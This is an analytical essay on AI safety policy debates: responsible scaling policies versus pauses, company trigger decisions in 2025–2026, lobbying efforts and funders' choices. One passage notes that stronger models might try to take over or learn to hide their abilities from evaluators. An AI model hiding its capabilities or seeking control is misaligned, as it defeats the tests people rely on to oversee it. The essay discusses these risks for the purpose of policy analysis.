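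His plan relied on the difference between what a model can do and what it would try to do. Researchers can test fairly reliably whether a model can copy itself, by training it to do its best at the task. In the early years, companies would only have to show that their models were too weak to take over. Governments would see the policies in use and make them compulsory.

Once models were strong enough to take over, a company would have to show that its model would not try, which nobody knew how to do. Hubinger wanted companies to admit this in their policies by leaving an explicit gap for a future test based on understanding how a model works internally. If researchers had not invented the test in time, companies would have to stop scaling and put their effort into inventing it.

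Hubinger thought conditional pauses were politically realistic because companies and governments give up future benefits more readily than present ones. But when a model reaches the trigger, the benefits are no longer in the future, and the company probably has much more money at stake than when it made the promise.

Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, also defended RSPs that month, though neither thought they were enough. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published on 24 October, Christiano wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. He thought a lasting worldwide pause that also covered some computing hardware would reduce the risk more than RSPs could, but was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure that a pause in the West alone would help.

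Christiano guessed that very good policies, properly carried out, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. If the risk started at 10 percent, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would remain, and he thought people could reasonably complain that this was not "responsible". One reader of his Alignment Forum post found even the tenfold figure "wild", because so much depends on how difficult the underlying problem is. Christiano also expected voluntary policies to make regulation easier, and said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought otherwise.

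Karnofsky began *We're Not Ready* by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if companies developed advanced AI soon using their current approach. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would stop improving general AI and stop building the chips most useful for large training runs. It might have to spend decades paused or advancing in small steps.

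He worried that campaigners would get a "partial pause" with loopholes. He guessed that a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably do good even before other countries joined, because it would show them how serious the threat was. He thought a pause imposed by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it. He liked RSPs because people who thought the risk was remote, small or manageable could support them too.

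One commenter found the first half of Karnofsky's post so close to the case for an immediate pause that they wondered how far his conflicts of interest explained the second half. Readers had no way to answer this fair question, but they could still judge his argument about coalitions separately. The value of a broad coalition depends largely on whether its members will support stopping when the trigger condition is met, or agreed only because they expected never to have to stop.

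### Who has to prove what

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos (simeon_c, 2023) compared RSPs with a general international standard for managing risk. Under such standards, an organisation first states how much risk is acceptable, then shows that its risk is below that level. American regulators, for instance, require nuclear reactor designs to have a theoretical chance of core damage no higher than 1 in 10,000 a year. The RSPs listed dangerous abilities but did not state an acceptable level of risk.

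Anthropic's policy described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world. Campos asked whether that meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and doubted that Anthropic could demonstrate 1 in 1,000. Some forecasters and safety researchers he consulted put the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system above 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent. *Responsible Scaling*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and also recommended verifiable risk thresholds.

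Engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands large AI models, so an AI company that had to estimate its model's risk could easily invent a comforting number. Campos would reply that a company unable to estimate the risk has failed to show that it is acceptable.

Other critics thought RSPs misplaced the burden of proof. One complained that they let companies continue until somebody proved that a model was highly dangerous, when companies should have to prove that scaling was safe. A defender answered that companies were already supplying this proof by showing their models were too weak to do much harm, and thought this kept the risk below 1 percent for the time being. The defender accepted that the argument would fail for stronger models, which might also learn to hide their abilities. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether companies would respect the gap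 in Hubinger's plan than about the models of 2023.

Commenters on *We're Not Ready* also argued over whether Anthropic had promised to pause at all. Akash Wasil complained that the company had not made clear when it would pause or for how long. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear. Another critic called the security requirements a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it wanted, so it would never be forced to pause. Hubinger accepted that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause. But Anthropic did have to complete the checklist before it had an ASL-3 model, and it had promised to set conditions for the next level by then.

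Campos objected most strongly to an exception METR had suggested. A company could keep scaling if it thought the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of reducing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and thought it destroyed the commitment, since every company believes it is one of the good ones. He noted that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

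He also expected companies to use the phrase "responsible scaling" to persuade policymakers that safety was possible without slowing down. He suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. METR kept the name but edited its page on 26 October. Some readers had worried that people would think METR was presenting RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that worked reliably worldwide. The new wording said that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

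Hubinger found Campos's post frustrating because he agreed that the existing policies were insufficient. He saw their main disagreement as whether those policies would make later regulation easier. Campos thought dangerous models would arrive before governments had time to improve a weak first set of rules, while Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to create repeated opportunities for legislation. Lawmakers kept proposing AI bills after California passed SB 53, which supports Hubinger's view on that point. But Campos was right to doubt that companies would strengthen their promises over time.

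### Whether "pause" was a bad slogan

On 23 October, Clare proposed that AI campaigners demand safety requirements instead of an outright pause. England's most effective opponents of housebuilding, he wrote, call themselves the Campaign to Protect Rural England, and in the 1940s they helped to shape a system in which developers often struggle to get permission to build. He suggested that AI campaigners could likewise ask governments to make companies prove their models safe, with independent audits, ethics reviews and compensation for people whose livelihoods AI disrupted. If companies could not meet the requirements, AI development would stop for a while.

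At first Clare recommended rules that "ostensibly" aimed to prevent harm, which made the plan sound like a pause in disguise. After feedback he dropped the word and added that opponents of housing were wrong about the costs and benefits of strict rules, whereas AI safety advocates were right. Some readers still could not see how the plan differed from a pause, since a law requiring proof that an advanced model is safe amounts to a pause if nobody knows how to prove it.

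Polling gave Clare some support. One commenter cited survey estimates that 70 percent of the public wanted an AI regulator like the one for food and medicines, with 21 percent against, and that 51 percent favoured a pause on AI research, with 25 percent against. Regulation was more popular, but the pause still had two-to-one support, so demanding one was hardly bad politics with voters, though it might have been in a legislature.

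Others thought an extreme demand could help a moderate one. Extinction Rebellion called for Britain to reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and one commenter credited such demands with making the 2050 target mainstream. Another commenter pointed out that successful campaigns against genetically modified crops and nuclear power had openly opposed those technologies.

Geoffrey Miller rejected the assumption that campaigners mainly needed a policy. He considered regulation weak, slow and often ineffective. He thought the point of calling for a pause was to make people aware of the risk of extinction and to stigmatise the AI industry until it lost funding, recruits and prestige. He acknowledged that many PauseAI organisers would disagree. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he argued that the companies were easier targets than they looked, because they employed a few thousand people in a world of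 eight billion.

Unlike a conditional pause, a stigma needs no test and no legislature, which helps campaigners if governments refuse to act. But nobody can arrange for it to lift when companies have the right protections. One of Miller's critics thought AI might end up like nuclear power, with public alarm that could not be undone.

### The data centre moratorium of 2026

By 2026 people were having the same argument about a bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to place a moratorium on building data centres. Anton Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* (2026) that even people who cared only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause.

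Leicht did not expect the bill to pass. Its sympathisers came from the left of the Democratic Party and the populist right, and ideas that start on both flanks rarely win 60 votes in the Senate. Moderate Democrats had denounced it within hours. He also did not think it would help a milder version pass, because no moderates were proposing one.

Leicht was more afraid of what would happen if it succeeded. He expected people worried about jobs, the environment or the concentration of wealth to settle the details, because they had larger lobbies than people worried about extinction. Politicians facing an election would pass a domestic moratorium and leave the treaty for later. Money, chips and researchers would then move to other countries, possibly to autocracies. Leicht thought such a pause would be worse than none. Karnofsky, however, had thought that a moratorium passed by Congress might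 encourage other countries to act.

A supporter of a pause published a point-by-point reply, arguing that Leicht treated politics as fixed when public concern about AI was rising quickly, and that it hardly mattered which country led a race that ended in extinction. The supporter added that Leicht's fears would come true only if safety advocates were powerful enough to win a pause but too weak to influence its terms. The supporter expected American security officials to oppose a pause by the United States alone, leading the president to veto it or negotiate an international one.

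Leicht answered that this also required a narrow range of outcomes. The officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular bill for months or years, but not strong or determined enough to kill it. Both criticisms have some merit, since neither writer had much evidence about how a coalition would behave after winning.

Leicht's own plan was to start with transparency and whistleblower protection, build a market for independent audits, and then pass narrow laws to fix the problems auditors found. His critic asked what would happen if an audit showed that a model was too dangerous. A conditional pause has an advantage over Leicht's plan here because it specifies in advance which result would make a company stop.

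### What became of the promise to stop

Only Anthropic had an RSP when Hubinger wrote his post. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), sixteen companies meeting in Seoul promised to publish similar frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish their frameworks, which resembles the second stage of Hubinger's plan. But the state did not choose the triggers or require anyone to pause.

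In early 2025 a commenter under *RSPs are pauses done right* wrote that the plan now looked worse. The commenter saw little chance that, if powerful AI was coming soon, 80 percent of companies would have reasonable policies in time or that governments would enforce them. Even Anthropic had not yet set its requirements for ASL-4. The commenter thought the title might be roughly right about RSPs backed by regulation, but wrong about voluntary ones. Hubinger replied that regulation had been part of his plan from the start.

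When models did approach the triggers, companies added protections and continued. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed these protections, so it put them in place and released the model. The critic of the checklist had predicted much the same, though the policy did give Anthropic a deadline for its security work.

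OpenAI's Astra model came closer to causing a conditional pause. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level and began releasing the model two days later, reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The trigger evidently affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI itself decided when its protections were good enough.

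Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause. A new version of its policy, with published safety roadmaps and risk reports, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

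Like a surgical pause, the new rule has the respectable aim of keeping a careful company from handing the lead to a careless one. But a company in a close race has no significant lead, so the exception applies just when the temptation to take risks is greatest. Campos had warned about this in 2023. A defender of the original pause letter had similarly argued that a company deciding for itself when to pause faces the same competitive pressure that makes it scale. The change is strong evidence against relying on voluntary conditional pauses, but weak evidence against compulsory ones, which would bind competitors too.

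Anthropic's Dario Amodei seemed to accept that companies could not do this alone when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, was "starting to happen across the industry". He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn described the company's warnings that year as a call for a worldwide pause and judged a pause structurally unlikely, but Amodei's three proposals were milder than a pause.

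OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Outside evaluation was the only one of the three steps that Anthropic had committed to on its own. The evaluators might well find that a model had become too capable for its safeguards, but Anthropic's February 2026 policy still allowed it to continue if a competitor was close behind.

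## Who should lobby, how openly, and who would pay

Campaigners for either an immediate or a conditional pause needed someone to take their request to lawmakers. In 2023, few people in the AI safety community had ever lobbied. The community disagreed about whether newcomers should try, how much of their real opinion they should reveal, and which donors would pay for the work.

### Wasil's trip to Washington

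In the spring of 2023, Akash Wasil was helping the Center for AI Safety answer a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability, and he began to wonder what policymakers would think of the licensing system he was describing. After consulting 10 to 20 people in AI governance, he asked the center if he could go to Washington to find out. It agreed, and he went on to hold 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. The trip was his own idea, and in the dialogue by Akash and hath he calls it more of an "Akash thing".

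Wasil had little political experience beyond student politics and a college magazine. He recommends that people who want to learn the work read books about Congress, question people who have dealt with policymakers, and rehearse with officials who will give blunt criticism. He planned to hold a few meetings first and arrange many more only if those went reasonably well.

The congressional staffers Wasil met on his trip were curious, and some sent him work their offices were drafting or introduced him to colleagues. He met two members of Congress this way. Many staffers found it easy to believe that AI could threaten global security, and some were already worried, but they had no plans to work on the problem and were glad that someone else was. Wasil concluded that most of the trip's value probably came from finding the few staffers who might become allies, and he later introduced several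 of them to Thomas Larsen at the Center for AI Policy.

One less impressed reader had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018 and blamed their failure on their own social awkwardness. They pointed out that Wasil had written about Congress without mentioning its committees, whose chairs largely decide which bills advance. The members with the least power are also the easiest to visit, and their staff spend much of the day making visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important, especially to anyone trying to pass a particular bill. The criticism makes his friendly reception weaker evidence of influence, but it doesn't suggest that he did any harm.

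Wasil concluded that the AI safety community in Washington was "too dismissive of new policy efforts". He called the fear that inept newcomers could damage other people's work genuine and reasonable, but objected to how people acted on it. He wanted them to tell newcomers about specific mistakes they had seen, but mostly encountered a vaguer protectiveness. He also thought that outsiders overestimated how much was going on behind the scenes, especially in Congress. If he was right, telling newcomers to leave the work to professionals was poor advice, because hardly any professionals were doing it.

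Wasil was not a neutral witness, because he was judging people who had doubted him. The person who told him not to go may have known of a delicate negotiation that he could have upset, but been unable to tell him about it. But no critic seems to have described any damage from his meetings.

### The unilateralist's curse

Wasil was rumoured to have acted alone, which the community considered a serious fault. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a problem for groups in which any one member can do something that affects everybody, which they call the unilateralist's curse. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge whether the act would help. If the act is harmful, it takes only one overoptimistic person to do it, so the group will do too many harmful things even if its members are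 as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there in the nineteenth century, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten people and a 10 percent chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, compared with 10 percent if only one person could act.

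The curse also works in reverse. Even if the act is good, any of the ten may be able to veto it. If each then has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting, the group will block the act about 65 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, sometimes out of a sincere but mistaken view of the common good. A treaty that every country has to ratify has the same weakness, which would make a worldwide pause harder to achieve.

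People in the community could use the first half of the argument against Wasil, but the second half helps him. One of his 10 to 20 advisers explicitly opposed the trip. If the trip was a good idea and each adviser independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance of at least one objection was 65 percent with ten advisers and 88 percent with twenty. He should therefore have expected about one objection even if he was right to go, and a rule of obeying every objector would have stopped most good trips. But he could not claim that a majority approved, since most of his advisers were unsure.

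Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They can do this by sharing evidence and reasoning. Each person can also imagine that they are the most optimistic member of the group and that everyone else has decided against the act, then ask whether it still looks worthwhile. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the act seems to do more good than harm, but when four people are able to act, each should do so only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

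Wasil had done some of this by consulting so many people. He later wished he had circulated a document, which would have done more because his advisers could have seen and answered one another's objections. He thought Larsen had set a good example by writing out his reasoning when starting the Center for AI Policy.

All these figures assume that people make mistakes independently. If ten people do, and each has a 10 percent chance of error, the chance that a majority of six or more is wrong is only about 1 in 7,000. But people in AI safety often have the same friends, read the same blogs and depend on the same donors. If all ten always made the same mistake, the majority would be wrong 10 percent of the time, and consulting ten people would be no better than consulting one. A newcomer might therefore learn more from a former congressional staffer than from another AI researcher.

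The curse also matters less when people can undo a mistake. They can easily recover from a dull meeting with a junior staffer, but they cannot make the public forget a famous open letter. The curse was therefore a better argument against some public campaigns than against Wasil's meetings.

### How much to say

Advocates who went to Washington had to decide how frank to be about the danger of AI and what they ideally wanted governments to do. Wasil mentioned that people might lose control of AI, but usually as one of several threats. He later thought he should have emphasised it more. He felt that the community's culture had discouraged him from speaking directly, though he accepted that some people in Washington would lose influence if they said everything they believed.

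The Center for AI Policy was frank about the danger but did not ask for a pause. Its director, Green-Lowe, wrote in 2025 that a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than his own bill, if governments could enact and enforce it. But when his staff raised a ban or a pause with congressional staffers, they tended to get "blank stares" and a quick end to the meeting. When they talked about mandatory security audits, the staffers invited them back, introduced them to more senior colleagues and asked them to edit bills.

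This is good evidence for choosing a modest request, since by then the Center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if many advocates asked for a moratorium for years, because a strange idea may become familiar with repetition. Green-Lowe was also open about his opinion of a moratorium, publishing it where any staffer could read it.

In October 2023 Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture and his co-author Gabe accused many of their colleagues of being dishonest about wanting to stop progress towards human-level AI. The two had discussed pauses with investors, politicians and members of the safety community. Too many, they wrote, thought a stop would be great but infeasible, and that anyone who asked for one would lose the chance to be heard on more modest measures. These people therefore kept quiet, while taking care not to say anything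 literally false. Leahy and Gabe called this lying because it predictably led others to false beliefs.

They also complained that the silence made their work harder. They had often been told that they were a minority voice and that most of the safety community disagreed with stopping at once. Each person who stayed quiet made it a little harder for the next to speak. They objected particularly to colleagues who loudly endorsed RSPs while privately thinking that a saner world would have stopped. They wanted Open Philanthropy and the group that had proposed RSPs to say publicly that a sane world would stop AI progress, and that without a stop there was more than a 10 percent chance that everyone would die.

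Leahy and Gabe singled out Paul Christiano as "the loudest silence". He happened to publish his views on a pause the same day. This answered the charge of silence but confirmed part of their suspicion, since he, a leading supporter of RSPs, believed that an effective worldwide pause would reduce the risk further.

The most popular reply accused Leahy and Gabe of winning the argument by redefining "lie". The commenter wrote that withholding an opinion can mislead people, but most people would not call it a lie. The commenter also argued that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, as long as they do not deny wanting $20. This seems right, though a narrower charge of dishonesty still applies to anyone who did deny the policy they really wanted.

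Another commenter asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and in company safety teams believed the proposed statement. If they did not, the demand would accuse them of secret dishonesty when they honestly disagreed. An animal-welfare campaigner thought that no social movement would have made progress by refusing to compromise. Someone answered that AI was different because it threatened everyone's survival, including the people asked to stop. The campaigner replied that higher stakes do not change which strategy is most likely to work.

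A reader who disliked the post's combative tone gave the thread's best example of excessive caution. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and so did Altman. When another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The reader thought this was a lie of omission. But Altman ran an AI company, so his evasion is poor evidence of excessive caution among researchers and advocates.

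Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy answered a similar accusation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had suggested that people in effective altruism describe the danger in mild terms largely because of what they can say in polite company. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser replied that he had thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, though he was less sure when he took other people's opinions into account. He said he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone can be about a poorly understood future technology.

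Muehlhauser encouraged people who shared Yudkowsky's view to argue for it "loudly and repeatedly", because the main obstacle to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. But he credited most of the concrete progress so far, including export controls on chips and government AI safety institutes, to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view, to influence governments. His statement supports people with strong beliefs speaking frankly in public, but it gives a funder little reason to pay for campaigns instead of quieter work.

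### What the funders supported

American tax law would have kept many foundations from funding lobbying, whatever they thought of it. The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) organisation, a non-profit that can lobby freely and endorse candidates. Donors cannot deduct gifts to such a group from their taxes, and many foundations and charitable funds cannot give to one at all. A former employee of the Center estimated that these rules made about 38 percent of American giving unavailable. Some of the refusals advocates received may therefore have had nothing to do with their strategy.

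The same person estimated from public grant records that less than 2 percent of reported AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. Because many grants are private, the person gave a 90 percent confidence range of 1 to 15 percent for the true figure. Someone familiar with AI safety funding gave a best guess of 2.5 percent, or about $20 million of an estimated $800 million a year. Given such a wide range, little can be concluded except that research received far more money than advocacy.

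Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the most important funder. Its staff wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that, for many policy goals, they were unsure whether success would be good or bad for society in the long run. This "sign uncertainty", as they called it, was one reason for caution and often led them to give a goal low priority.

A hypothetical example shows why such a funder might prefer research. Suppose a proposed law has a 55 percent chance of doing good and a 45 percent chance of doing equal harm. Passing it is then worth, on average, only 10 percent as much as passing a law certain to do the same good. If researchers could first find out whether the law would do good or harm, the funder could support it only if it would do good, which would raise that figure to 55 percent. This reasoning fails if the research never settles the question or takes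 so long that somebody else writes the law.

Open Philanthropy funded some advocacy. In a December 2023 comment on the post *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* (2023), a critic complained that the foundation was too wary of campaigns and lobbying. Staff member tlevin, who wrote the post and helped choose the foundation's AI governance grants, replied that it was fairly keen on such work but had needed time to hire people who could judge it. The grants mentioned in the exchange went to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and to the policy analyst Sam Hammond. Open Philanthropy also recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington on both present harms and catastrophic risks.

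Speaking personally, the staff member, who helped to distribute the money, thought that the Center for AI Policy was doing good work but did not yet have much of a track record. They thought the pause letter had been useful in Europe because it started a public conversation that made quieter discussions with officials more productive. They were unsure about PauseAI, because demanding a pause might backfire with the experts whom politicians consult, and because activists sometimes overstated their claims. They also thought advocates should try to keep the issue bipartisan and avoid making more enemies among machine-learning researchers and people who study AI bias. These warnings closely match the objections to the advocacy turn.

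Open Philanthropy's relations with the political right caused a separate dispute. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, believed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, and thought this was because its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was active in Democratic politics. In November 2024 Muehlhauser, again as lukeprog (2024), tried to correct misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's grants. He confirmed that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. But he said that the limits were much narrower than Habryka claimed, that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors, and that promising projects were scarcer than money.

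One critic replied that Good Ventures provided about 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its reluctance mattered much more than Muehlhauser implied. Muehlhauser denied the figure, particularly for his own team. Good Ventures later became open to funding a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. So the restriction was real, though its extent is disputed. The explanation based on Moskovitz's politics comes from Habryka, who says his own organisation lost the foundation's support.

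Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, was more willing to pay for campaigns. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives much of his money, funded the Center for AI Policy several times. It also funded PauseAI, Encode (one of the groups behind California's SB 1047), and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Tallinn describes his approach as investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds. He admits that this works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon, because he cannot easily sell shares in private companies.

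The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, did much of its own advocacy. It could afford this because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given it a very large donation. It seldom funded other lobbying organisations, though it gave Encode a fairly large grant.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

In May 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the Center would have to close within weeks unless it found new donors. It had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep its ten employees. His appeal became the first post in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series in which he argued that AI safety donors were neglecting political advocacy.

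According to Green-Lowe, several donors wrote six-figure cheques in 2024 after half an hour on Zoom. He needed about 80 hours to recruit a new employee but only about one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary. In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. He unsuccessfully approached Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. Some told him that they had better opportunities or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that the Center was not worth funding. None would give him a specific criticism of its work.

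Green-Lowe defended that work, saying three congressional offices had accepted the Center's changes to their bills, though he could not name the offices without breaking Washington etiquette. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. The Center had also endorsed about a dozen bills. One would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, and Green-Lowe was appalled that no other organisation had publicly endorsed it.

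At least one major donor had told Green-Lowe that it judged groups by estimating how much good their proposed laws would do and how close those laws had come to passing. He did not see why this should count against the Center, whose proposals were less likely to pass than most but would do much more good. A law with a 1 percent chance of passing is worth as much as one with a 10 percent chance if it would do ten times as much good. But small probabilities are hard to estimate, and a donor who thought the chance was one in a thousand would reasonably give the money to someone else.

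He mostly blamed the way the funders made decisions. He estimated that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and that major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. He also complained that they scored applications without written criteria. He sent an advance copy of this criticism to the five largest institutional donors, and several people corrected details, but this didn't change his mind. If funders did lack political expertise, they might have undervalued good lobbying, but they could also have relied on outside advice to compensate.

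The most forceful reply in the comments was that individual donors should be wary of supporting an organisation that every major funder had turned down. The commenter argued that funders know things they cannot publish, such as whether an organisation has offended people in Congress or is getting in the way of better groups. This is the advice of Bostrom and colleagues applied to charity, since a donor who gives after everyone else has refused is probably the most optimistic of the potential donors.

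The refusals should count for more if the funders reached them independently. Suppose each of eight funders has a 50 percent chance of rejecting a worthwhile organisation. If they decide independently, all eight will reject it less than 1 percent of the time, so eight refusals would be strong evidence that something was wrong with the organisation. If they all relied on the same two informants, the chance could be as high as 25 percent. Green-Lowe said he would probably have accepted the funders' judgement if they had told him whom the Center had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic.

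Green-Lowe came to believe that Larsen's departure was the main reason. Larsen left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after starting the Center. As Green-Lowe understood it, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, doubted that the Center could succeed before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and writing. A donor who had trusted Larsen could easily treat his departure as a bad sign, but Green-Lowe thought donors had given it far too much weight. He was still willing to try a plan he expected to fail, because so much was at stake.

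After the Center closed later in 2025, the former employee who had studied the grant records gave a less flattering account of it. According to this account, the Center had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funders said these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. Nobody the former employee consulted thought the Center had done more harm than good. This account is more persuasive than Green-Lowe's about the Center's mistakes, because the former employee sympathised with the organisation and had expected to blame the funders.

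Others offered explanations the funders had not given. One commenter, who worked in government relations, suspected that articles tying advocates to their donors had made it risky to fund federal lobbying. Another thought that funders with investments in AI companies, or close ties to investors, would avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident that this had hurt the Center. Holly Elmore had made a similar complaint about funding for pause campaigns.

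The investment theory explains some cases poorly. Tallinn had a stake in Anthropic and funded the Center anyway. MIRI, which wanted AI development to stop altogether, had no obvious reason to protect the companies and still declined. The theory may still explain part of Open Philanthropy's behaviour, since people can sincerely trust a company partly because their friends and relatives work there. Muehlhauser responded to a related suspicion by citing a colleague's list of foundation staff and grantees who had publicly criticised AI companies. Two of the people listed were not grantees, but plenty of other examples remained.

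The suggestion about press coverage is more plausible, though still unproven. In the exchange about advocacy grants, the Open Philanthropy staff member said that an "increasingly adversarial environment" limited how open the foundation could be without harming its partners. That better explains why the foundation gave no public reasons than why it refused to pay.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Open Philanthropy appealed to other philanthropists, who it thought could help build a more effective coalition. Much more money for political advocacy arrived within a year, though mainly for elections. Public First Action's $80 million would have covered the Center's minimum budget for fifty years.

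## Which objections changed what campaigners did

A change of plan does not prove that an objection mattered, because campaigners often do what a critic wants for their own reasons. For example, the Center for AI Policy asked Congress for safety audits instead of a pause. Critics of the pause campaign would have approved, but the director's reason was that staffers lost interest at any mention of a pause.

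An objection counts as heeded only if there is a documented link between it and a change, and as overridden only if campaigners knew of it. Some decisions match an objection but have no documented link to it, and these can be called "unlinked". Campaigners can heed one objection and override another in the same decision. An objection they had never heard fits none of these three classes.

Most of the evidence comes from campaigners' own accounts of their motives. Few people enjoy admitting that a critic was right, so some objections probably changed what campaigners did without being credited. People also tend to remember decisions that turned out well by luck as well reasoned.

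### The design of the extinction statement

One forum user refused to sign the March 2023 pause letter because of its additional demands, but would have signed a letter calling only for the pause.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on extinction published two months later, made no policy demand. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the 22 words could unite experts who disagreed about the exact risks or the right remedies. He said that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". The statement's preamble gives two more aims, to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously.

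David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told Canadian parliamentarians that he had initiated the statement. He said that for most of his time in the field, human extinction was a taboo subject and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. A very short text let such researchers admit they were worried without defending a whole programme. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private.

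The organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and it then spread to the AI companies. Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that many of the signatories were leading figures who had not signed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety also listed climate scientists, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia as signatories.

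Akash Wasil, who helped with the drafting, remembers a less deliberate process. In his dialogue with hath, he says he first wondered what another open letter could achieve. He describes it as one of about 20 projects, with a vague idea of how it would help rather than a master plan. His account is compatible with Hendrycks's, since people can design a text carefully without expecting much from it. But Hendrycks was speaking on the day of publication, when he had good reason to make the design sound purposeful.

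Campaigners heeded the worry about losing experts' support, though the evidence for this is only moderate. Hendrycks attributed the missing demands to a wish to keep experts together, but did not say that critics of the pause letter had persuaded him.

Two other features of the statement have no confirmed link to an objection. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war but not with climate change. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader found this odd, because climate change is the major risk that the world is handling relatively well. Others were glad, including one who expected that mentioning climate change would bring attacks from the American left, for not caring enough about the climate, and from the right, for inventing another fake crisis. Readers also noticed that Elon Musk had not signed, and some guessed that the organisers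 had avoided him because he was controversial. These guesses are sensible, but no drafter seems to have confirmed them.

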